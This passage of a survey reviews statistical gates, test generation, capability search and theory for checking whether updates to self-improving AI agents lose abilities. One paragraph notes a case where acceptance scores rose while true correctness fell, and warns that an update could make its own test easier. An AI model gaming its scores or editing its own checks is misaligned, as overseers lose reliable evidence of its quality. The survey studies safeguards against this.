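Stricter tests also reject more good updates. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations per test, a useful update had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at the 5% level but only 4.6% at the level allowed for the tenth test. In another simulation, which adjusted the settings of a numerical method, an informal check on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none in 2,000 runs but used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each update also accepted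 none, with slightly fewer comparisons, so the whole-run allowance had no measurable benefit there.

Wu and colleagues also used the method while training an image classifier. The gate accepted the first update, which raised accuracy by 11.9 points over 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The new classifier fixed the old one's errors on 3,941 draws but misclassified 954 (3.8%) that the old one had classified correctly, so the gate had correctly certified an improvement that included losses. It rejected the second update, which fixed errors on 401 draws and introduced them on 405.

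REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, gives a similar guarantee for the whole run while using the same test set in every round. The process that proposes updates receives no scores or individual results, only which candidate the gate accepted, if any. The test set can therefore influence later candidates in only a limited number of ways.

Suppose each round has two candidates and the gate has accepted one update before round 3. It could have accepted either candidate in round 1 or round 2, which makes four possible histories. In general, with K candidates per round and p acceptances before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. For a given history, the test set has no further influence on the next candidates, so an ordinary paired test is valid for them. REUSE divides its error allowance among all the histories that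 could occur.

The allowance for a single test soon becomes tiny, but the improvement needed to pass grows slowly. It is roughly

√(2 × d × ln(2/δ)/n)

where δ is the allowance for that test. With 10,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, 10% disagreement and a total allowance of 5%, a candidate must be about 1.2 points better to pass reliably in round 1. In round 100, after three acceptances, δ is smaller by a factor of about 4 trillion, yet the necessary improvement is only 2.7 points.

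REUSE also addresses rolling baselines. Each time it accepts an update, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement and adds this to a running total. At the chosen confidence level, the current version is better than the original by at least that total.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest cover. A language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds. The table shows results from 30 runs with 2,000 test examples. An acceptance is false if the change did not improve the program's performance on 50,000 separate examples.

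| Gate | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with any gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Error allowance split equally over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE avoided false acceptances without giving up progress, but the greedy gate reached equally high final performance. The greedy gate wrongly accepted 75 updates, nearly a fifth of all those it accepted, but they did no lasting damage to average performance on this task. The case for a stricter gate is stronger where a bad update does significant harm while in use or is hard to reverse.

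*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts possible histories in a similar way and uses the count to calculate how large a test set must be to keep losses below a chosen size. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead bases each decision on fresh, independent runs of both the current agent and the candidate.

### Limiting the tasks an update may break

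SAGE is closer to the strict reading of non-regression, because it limits losses separately from gains. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed it for agents that edit a written document of skills. Let w be the number of stored tasks that only the candidate solves, ℓ the number that only the current version solves, and N the total that the current version solves. SAGE accepts the edit only if it meets three conditions:

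- w − λℓ is positive, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many gains it takes to make up for one loss.
- A paired test shows that chance is unlikely to explain the balance of gains and losses.
- ℓ/N, the share of solved tasks that the edit breaks, is no more than a chosen cap.

Suppose the current version solves 100 stored tasks, λ is 1 and the cap is 5%. A candidate that gains 20 tasks and loses 8 meets the first condition. It also meets the second, since a candidate only as good as the current version would do this well less than 2% of the time. But it loses 8% of the solved tasks, so SAGE rejects it. PACE has no such cap and could accept the same candidate, depending on the order of its wins and losses.

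Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate on five benchmarks and four models. Accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved tasks under SAGE in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, SAGE reduced the share from 42.8% to 0% on office tasks and from 36.5% to 0% on mathematics. SAGE uses this share to select edits, which accounts for some of the reduction. A gate could also avoid breaking tasks by rejecting every edit, but SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations, so it was clearly accepting useful ones.

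An edit with an observed loss of 0% may still break tasks outside the sample. If it breaks none of 60 solved tasks, the 95% upper limit on its true loss rate is about 5%. The cap and the test apply to each edit separately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not control the error rate over a whole run, because the same test set is used repeatedly.

### How TRUST decides

The four gates above require evidence that a candidate is better. They therefore rule out an update that makes a system cheaper but no more capable, and they can reject many small improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST that uses a non-inferiority test instead.

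TRUST limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the version they replace by at least the margin ε. If a run accepts ten updates and two of them are that much worse, the share for that run is 20%. This limit is less strict than one on the chance of making any mistake, because it allows more mistakes as more updates are accepted. In each round, TRUST takes the following steps.

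1. **Set the required evidence.** TRUST starts with an error budget q and by default spends an equal part of it in each round. With q = 0.30 and 30 rounds, each round spends 0.01. The probability of error allowed for the test is this amount multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, up to a fixed maximum. It is 1% before any acceptances and can reach 5% after four, because one mistake among five accepted updates raises the rate less than one mistake alone. A language model can increase or reduce the spending after reading about the candidate and earlier rounds. Poor advice may waste the budget, but it does not invalidate the guarantee.

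2. **Compare the versions on randomly chosen tasks.** TRUST converts each difference in score to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a clear win for the candidate, 0.5 a tie and 0 a clear loss. If the candidate were worse by exactly the margin, the average would be (1 − ε)/2. For a margin of 10 points, this is 0.45.

3. **Accumulate evidence.** The evidence, called an *e-value*, starts at 1. For each task, TRUST multiplies it by

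   1 + η × (Y − u)/u

   where Y is the result on the 0-to-1 scale, u is the threshold from the previous step and η is the size of the bet. With η = 0.5 and u = 0.45, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5.

4. **Correct for reused tasks.** TRUST raises u by β × ζ, where ζ is the probability that the next task has already appeared in a test and β is an allowance for the resulting bias. With β = 0.01 and only reused tasks, u becomes 0.46.

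5. **Decide.** TRUST accepts the candidate as soon as the evidence reaches 1 divided by the allowed probability of error, for example 100 if that probability is 1%. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the current version.

PACE ignores ties, but here they count in the candidate's favour because a tie is evidence against a large loss. A candidate that matched the current version on every task would reach 100 after 86 new tasks, or after 109 reused tasks with the correction.

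Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems, with two language models. They ran each of the six combinations of task set and model five times, for 30 rounds per run. The validation set contained 200 tasks, and they used a separate set of 300 to measure the true effect of each update. The figures below are averages over the six combinations.

| Gate | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Maximum drawdown | Final gain |
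|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 4.963 points | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 0.01 points | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 0.047 points | 24.8 points |

*Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall from one version to any later one. If successive versions score 60, 66, 61 and 70, it is 5 points. TRUST nearly eliminated such falls and had the highest average gain, although PACE made slightly fewer mistakes. Two forms of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted a total of three updates in all the runs, which shows that a strict whole-run limit can let through very few updates when there are only 200 validation tasks.

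TRUST's drawdown was low partly because it seldom changed anything. It accepted between 11% and 21% of the candidates that were real improvements, depending on the combination. The 300 separate tasks also measure each change only roughly. If results differ on 10% of tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so some of the updates in the first column may have been mislabelled.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, q = 0.30 and ε = 10 points, it ensures that on average no more than 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. An update that loses 9 points does not count as a mistake, and because TRUST compares each candidate with the current version, such losses could accumulate. The theorem does not rule this out, though the experiments give good reason to think it rarely happens on tasks like these.

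The guarantee also requires β to be large enough to cover the bias from reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right value. In one of their combinations, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement when there was no correction, compared with 10% at β = 0.01 and none at β = 0.03. The final gain was highest at β = 0.01.

### What the guarantees assume

| Gate | What it limits | Separate limit on broken tasks |
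|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting each candidate that is no better | No |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of ever accepting one, using fresh samples | No |
| REUSE | The chance of ever accepting one, using a single test set | No |
| SAGE | The chance of accepting each one, and the share of stored tasks it breaks | Yes |
| TRUST | The expected share of accepted updates that lose at least the margin | No |

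All five gates need a score that measures what people care about. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while an external measure of correctness fell. A statistical gate would have accepted those updates with high statistical confidence. Wu and colleagues require the grader, the test data and the record of the error allowance to stay outside the part of the system that updates can modify, so that an update cannot make its own test easier. But they point out that no error allowance can correct for a badly chosen objective.

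The guarantees also assume that test tasks are random draws from a single, unchanging distribution. An open-ended task family has no agreed distribution, so a developer has to choose a substitute, such as last month's requests, and the gate's guarantee then applies only to that substitute. ZayxShawn notes that PACE cannot certify improvements that its test set does not show, and it cannot detect losses that the test set does not show.

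Even with a fixed distribution, finite data remain informative only if there are limits on how a system can modify itself. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider the set of all prediction rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to be able to learn from a large enough random sample, whatever the distribution, only if this set has limited *capacity*. Capacity is the largest number of examples that the rules in the set can label in every possible way.

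For example, an agent might use a polynomial to separate two kinds of point on a line, and raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labelling of 100 different points, including a random one, so a perfect fit to them would be no evidence that the agent had learned anything. The paper recommends accepting a modification only if it improves validation results by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. This protects the agent's ability to learn from one fixed distribution, but it does not ensure that the agent keeps each skill it already has. The proof also does not cover a changing stream of tasks.

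A result from one distribution of tasks can limit the loss rate on another if the two are similar enough. If no task is more than ten times as common among a user's requests as in the tested distribution, the user's loss rate is at most ten times the rate on the tested distribution. For the sample of 300 tasks without a loss, the user's limit is therefore about 10%. But 40% of a currency trader's requests might be conversions that make up only 0.5% of the tested distribution. Conversions are then 80 times as common among her requests, so her limit is about 80%, which is almost no protection. The sample gives no limit for kinds of task that the tester's sampling could never have produced.

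## What can be learned about tasks that were never tested?

To learn about tasks that a random sample could not have included, a developer can search for new ones, predict results from a profile of each version's abilities, or measure how much the update changed the model overall.

### Searching for inputs that an update broke

*Regression fuzzing* automatically generates inputs to find ones on which two versions of a system disagree. *DiffGAN* (2024) describes DRFuzz, a regression fuzzing tool for neural networks. DRFuzz alters existing inputs, such as labelled images, using *mutation rules*, which might brighten a picture or rotate it slightly. It looks for altered inputs that the old version classifies correctly and the new one doesn't, and it gives priority to the rules that have produced the most varied failures.

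This works for images because a slightly rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the old label still applies. Small changes to a text are more likely to make the old answer wrong. For example, if a rule replaces "must" with "may" in a contract, the correct summary changes too. *DiffGAN* avoids the need for labels by also keeping inputs on which two models merely disagree, but the new model may disagree with the old one because it has improved.

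In software, a language model can write the tests. *ADAPT* (2026) gives an agent a proposed change to a program and asks for tests that pass on the new version and fail on the old one. Together, the tests must run every executable line the change touched. The agent may not edit existing code or tests, so it cannot meet the target by altering the program. These tests record what the change added. To look for lost behaviour, the method would instead require tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Someone would still have to decide whether each loss was intentional.

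### Letting a model invent the tasks

Fuzzing stays close to the inputs it starts with, so it is unlikely to discover a kind of task nobody had considered. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) search more widely by having one model, the *scientist*, invent tasks for another, the *subject*.

In each round, the scientist sees a random selection of the tasks found so far and writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, with instructions and a scoring method. It tries the tasks on the subject and adjusts their difficulty. It then compares the family with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. Tasks it consistently passes are recorded as capabilities, and tasks it consistently fails are recorded as weaknesses.

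With GPT-4o as both the scientist and the model being tested, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog". Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic grader mostly agreed with human judgments (an F1 score of 0.86), but it was less reliable on very difficult tasks and slightly too lenient overall.

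A developer could run this search on the predecessor before an update, keep the tasks it reliably solves, and give them to the successor. Lu and colleagues did something similar with two unrelated models. They gave GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks to Llama 3 8B, which did much worse on multi-step reasoning but came closer on imaginative writing. Before an update, the search would add tasks that no user had yet requested to the baseline record. However, the generous grader could hide a loss by accepting a bad answer from the successor.

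The search was also far from complete. About 27% of all proposals were new, and the rate was still around 20% at the end, so another thousand rounds would probably have added nearly 200 tasks. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist gave similar collections, but this did not mean that they had found most of the possible tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the search found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including many that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists. Their experiments cover only text tasks with a single reply, which leaves out most of the work that people give to agents.

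### Searching for better test suites

A developer can also search for sets of tests instead of individual tasks. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called TeSearch to produce the optimised test suite that Pu and colleagues mention in their survey.

TeSearch prompts a language model to write a complete test suite for a piece of code, then scores the suite on two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the code's lines that the tests run. The *mutation score* is the share of small deliberate errors that make at least one test fail. TeSearch multiplies the two scores and keeps the best suites of each size. It then gives the model two of these suites, marks the lines and errors they miss, and prompts it for a better suite of a specified size. The aim is a suite small enough to run after every change.

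Cheng and colleagues tried this on eight parts of the harness of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.4 wrote 64 revisions of each part, some meant to preserve its behaviour and others to change it. After two people checked them, 470 remained, of which 217 changed behaviour and 253 did not. TeSearch wrote its tests from the original code. A suite rejected any revision that failed a test the original had passed.

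| | Existing tests | TeSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-changing revisions rejected | 25.3% | 59.9% |
| Harmless revisions rejected | 0% | 4.0% |
| Average time per decision | 5.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The share of changes caught varied a lot between parts of the code. In the part that reads the model's written commands, existing tests caught 4% of the changes and TeSearch caught 56%. In the part that merges configuration settings, TeSearch caught 95%.

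These gains are useful, but the suites still missed 40% of the changes. On a separate collection of 129 pieces of code, TeSearch's suites caught 92% to 98% of the small deliberate errors. This suggests that a suite with a high mutation score can still miss many realistic changes. GPT-5.4 wrote the harmful changes on request, basing each on a way that an innocent improvement can go wrong, so the suites could catch accidental changes at a different rate.

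The gate's value also depends on how often revisions change behaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed revisions do. At the measured rates, TeSearch would reject 60 of those 100 and 36 of the 900 harmless ones. More than a third of its rejections would be false alarms, and it would accept 40 revisions that change behaviour.

TeSearch's tests also require specific details, such as which separator the code puts between items or which error message it raises. A successor could therefore fail the check by doing something better, which makes the check stricter than the strict reading of non-regression.

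### Tests that preserve old mistakes

Tests written from the predecessor's behaviour can also preserve its mistakes. In October 2026, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often this happens in the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers inserted artificial faults into 145 past code changes, using only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then gave a language model the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the differences between the two, but never the changed code without the fault. The model wrote a test and had up to six rounds to correct it.

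Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the resulting tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so anyone who later fixed the fault would break a test. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. Test generators normally keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault.

After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the faults. Real faults may behave differently from artificial ones, but the study shows how a growing test suite can make a program harder to correct.

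A baseline record for an AI system has the same weakness if a model writes the tests from the predecessor's answers, so someone has to check those answers against another source before adding the tests to the record.

### Why a search cannot show how common losses are

If a search finds a task that the predecessor reliably solves and the successor reliably fails under the same conditions, the strict claim is false, no matter how the search found the task. The tester should confirm the result with new runs of both versions, because a long search will find some apparent losses by chance.

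The share of losses among the tasks tried, however, is a very poor estimate of the share among users' requests. Suppose an update breaks only currency conversion, which makes up 0.5% of requests. A search finds its first failure when the fortieth task it tries is a conversion, and it spends its next 160 attempts on variations of that task. The successor fails 161 of the 200 tasks, or about 80%, although the update affects only 0.5% of requests.

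A search can be just as misleading when it finds nothing. A model may invent 5,000 tasks without ever proposing a currency conversion.

A developer can use the two methods in turn. Once a search has found that conversions fail, a random sample of 10,000 requests should contain about 50 conversions, enough for a rough estimate of how many users the loss affects. Without the search, the developer might not have thought to count conversions separately.

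### Predicting success from a single ability

Instead of looking for more tasks, a tester can try to predict the results on tasks that neither version has attempted. *Item response theory*, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, does this by separating the ability of the person or system from the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability and b is the difficulty of the item. If the two are equal, the system succeeds half the time.

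Suppose an update raises ability from 2.0 to 2.2. The table gives the predicted success rates and how often one independent run of each version would show a loss or a gain.

| Difficulty | Predecessor | Successor | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 90% | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 77% | 17% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 23% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 31% | 19% | 23% |

The successor is better at every difficulty, but at difficulty 1 it produces a negative flip on 17% of items (0.731 × 0.231). Running the predecessor twice would produce negative flips on about 20%. These losses come from randomness in the answers, and the update has slightly reduced them.

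The 17% figure depends on the runs being independent. Cacioli tested models repeatedly and found that they tend to answer a given question either always correctly or always incorrectly. A success rate of 73% could then mean that the predecessor always solves 73% of such items and never solves the rest. If the successor always solved those items and another 4%, there would be no losses. The two success rates alone are compatible with any loss rate from 0% to 23%, so they cannot show whether the strict claim holds.

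A more serious problem is that the formula assumes higher ability helps on every item. If a tester concludes that ability has risen, the formula implies that the successor is at least as likely as its predecessor to succeed at every task, including those nobody has tried. This implication comes from the choice of formula rather than from the test results.

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, overall success rose from 70% to 76%. A statistical model that gives each system a single ability score would predict about the same increase for spreadsheet formulas, which also started at 70%, but their success rate fell to 36%. Such a model cannot represent an update that improves most skills and damages one.

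A tester also needs to know the difficulty of a new task before anyone has tried it. Item response theory normally estimates difficulty from the results of many systems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that these estimates depend heavily on the choice of systems and benchmarks.

### Rating what each task demands

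Zhou and colleagues instead rate the task itself on 18 scales. These cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and other sources of difficulty such as the amount of work involved. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and each level has a written description and three examples. A question about where someone will look for an object that another person has secretly moved might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

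Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. They then tested 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on every scale. An ability of 4 means that the model succeeds on only about half the questions that require level 4 on that scale and no higher level on any other.

The 2026 version of the paper gives an example of how such a profile works. A model that DeepSeek derived from Qwen has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and similar abilities in logical and inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solves 90.5% of the benchmark. A harder set of olympiad problems requires levels around 4 or 5, and the model solves 13.3% of them.

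The profile also suggests how a benchmark score would change if an ability declined. Zhou and colleagues argue that reducing the model's quantitative ability from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, but reducing it to 1 would affect the score greatly. So a developer who saw no change on GSM8K after an update could have missed a substantial loss. The developer would need problems with demands between 3 and 4.5 to find it.

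Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict results on individual questions from the ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of its training data, and on whole benchmarks that were also left out. They also tested a language model trained to predict success directly from the question's text. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

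| What was new | Rated demands | Text of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks | 0.75 | Much lower than for new tasks |

The ratings keep much of their predictive value on unfamiliar tasks, which is evidence that results on untested tasks can be predicted. But the predictions become less reliable as the tasks become less familiar, particularly for models that reason before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the benchmarks, which contain few extremely difficult questions and cover only some of the possible combinations of demands. They expect broader data to improve the predictions, but this is still a hypothesis.

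These results also do not measure how well a predictor predicts regressions. A predictor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising that olympiad problems are harder than school arithmetic, which is true for both versions. It could still be poor at identifying the tasks on which the two versions differ, which predicting a regression requires.

### Why more dimensions help only partly

A profile with several abilities can represent some losses that a single score cannot. In an invented example, suppose an update raises a model's reasoning ability from 3 to 4 but lowers its knowledge from 4 to 3.5. Let the probability of success on a task be

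P = 1/(1 + e^−(a × reasoning + c × knowledge − 3))

where a and c are the weights of the two abilities for that task. If a task depends mostly on reasoning (a = 1, c = 0.2), success rises from 69% to 85%. If it depends mostly on knowledge (a = 0.2, c = 1), success falls from 83% to 79%. A tester who knew the two profiles could predict this fall for a medical question that neither version had ever seen.

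However, the formula still makes the original assumption separately for each ability. It predicts no loss on any task if neither ability has fallen, and it makes the same prediction for any two tasks with the same weights. An update that damages spreadsheet formulas but leaves similar calculations intact will go unnoticed unless one of the scales distinguishes between them. Zhou and colleagues' scales are deliberately general, so a spreadsheet formula and a physics calculation could easily receive the same ratings.

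The tester could add a scale for spreadsheets, then another for dates in spreadsheets, and so on, but each new scale needs its own tests. If every task had its own scale, the profile would be a list of all tasks, and nobody can write that list.

Some losses also have little to do with what a task demands. The model that Li and colleagues trained often found the right answer but failed to stop writing. On a scale for logical reasoning, this would have looked like weaker reasoning, or gone unnoticed with a more flexible grader.

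A profile is still useful when its predictions fail. If the profile predicts that the successor will solve 76% of spreadsheet formula tasks, but the successor solves only 36 of 100, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the developer should look for a more specific cause. But the developer can discover this failure only by testing spreadsheet formulas.

### Measuring how far the update moved the model

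Another approach measures how much the model has changed without testing the old tasks. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* between the two versions' probabilities:

KL = Σ p_old(y) × ln[p_old(y)/p_new(y)]

where the sum covers every possible output y. Suppose the old model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the new probabilities are 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If they are 50% and 50%, it is about 0.37.

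*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that how much a model forgets when trained on a new task can be predicted from its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the *new* task. The paper compares two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given answers, while in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Both methods reached similar performance on the new task, but the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less and had a smaller KL divergence from the original.

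In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the relationship between divergence and forgetting followed the same curve for supervised training and reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Shenfeld and colleagues then built a set of training answers that solved the new task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on these answers could do better than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence, at least in that setting, that divergence matters more than the training method.

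*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, training methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation in that drop. When the researchers compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a variant called Self-SFT, larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

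The two results may be compatible. According to *Retaining by Doing*, the evidence in *RL's Razor* came mostly from synthetic tasks, where researchers can hold nearly everything else constant. The figure in *Retaining by Doing* combines different models and datasets, and the same divergence may do more damage to some models than to others. The paper also estimated divergence from only 100 examples, and errors in that estimate would tend to weaken the correlation. Divergence may therefore be a good way to compare training runs from the same starting model but a poor way to compare unrelated updates.

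Sheng and Lu note that this research concerns controlled fine-tuning rather than real version updates. Their own signals for individual answers, some of which use the same kind of divergence, did not work consistently across real updates.

Even a strong average relationship would not show which abilities an update had damaged. If the old model gives one answer a probability of 90% and the new model gives it 10%, the divergence is 1.76 whether the update corrected a mistake or introduced one. A divergence of zero on the new task does not rule out a loss either, because the successor could match its predecessor on every input measured and still fail at something else.

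The measure is more useful for choosing between candidates. If two candidates do equally well on the new task, the developer has some reason to prefer the one that has diverged less from the predecessor, and to test the other more thoroughly before accepting it. To predict the loss from a given divergence, the developer would need results from earlier updates, including tests of the old tasks.

### What computability theory rules out

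None of these methods settles the strict claim. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do so for programs in general, by reading two versions and always working out whether the newer one has lost an ability.

No algorithm can check non-regression for every pair of programs. Given a predecessor that solves at least one task and any other program P, one can build a successor that first runs P and, once P has finished, does exactly what the predecessor would do. The successor keeps all of its predecessor's abilities if P eventually stops, but loses them all if P runs forever, because it never answers. An algorithm that could check non-regression for every pair could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

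The argument works only if programs may run for an unlimited time. With a limit of one minute per task, a tester could run the successor for a minute and see whether it had answered. Most language models also have fixed parameters and maximum input and output lengths, so they have a finite number of possible inputs and always stop. An algorithm could, in principle, compare two versions of such a model on every input, including the exact probabilities they give to each next token.

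Checking every possible input is practical for a small system. A program that approves loans using 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete comparison to finish in practice. For a fixed model, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation rather than Rice's theorem. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory, though developers normally impose such limits.

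The theorem also does not rule out a checking program that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", as long as the program may answer "don't know" whenever it fails to find a proof.

Researchers studying model-written tests had to accept a compromise of this kind. Some of the changes they made to the projects' code might have had no effect on its behaviour, and no algorithm could identify all such changes. They therefore asked a language model to write a test that distinguished the original code from the changed version, and kept the change only if one of a limited number of attempts succeeded. A successful test proved that the two versions behaved differently. If every attempt failed, either the versions were equivalent or the model had missed a test that would have distinguished them.

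For open-ended work, even comparing the two versions' outputs on every possible input would not fully show whether the update had lost any abilities. If all the answers were identical, the update would have lost nothing under those conditions. But almost any real update changes some answers, and someone would then have to decide which of the new ones were good enough.
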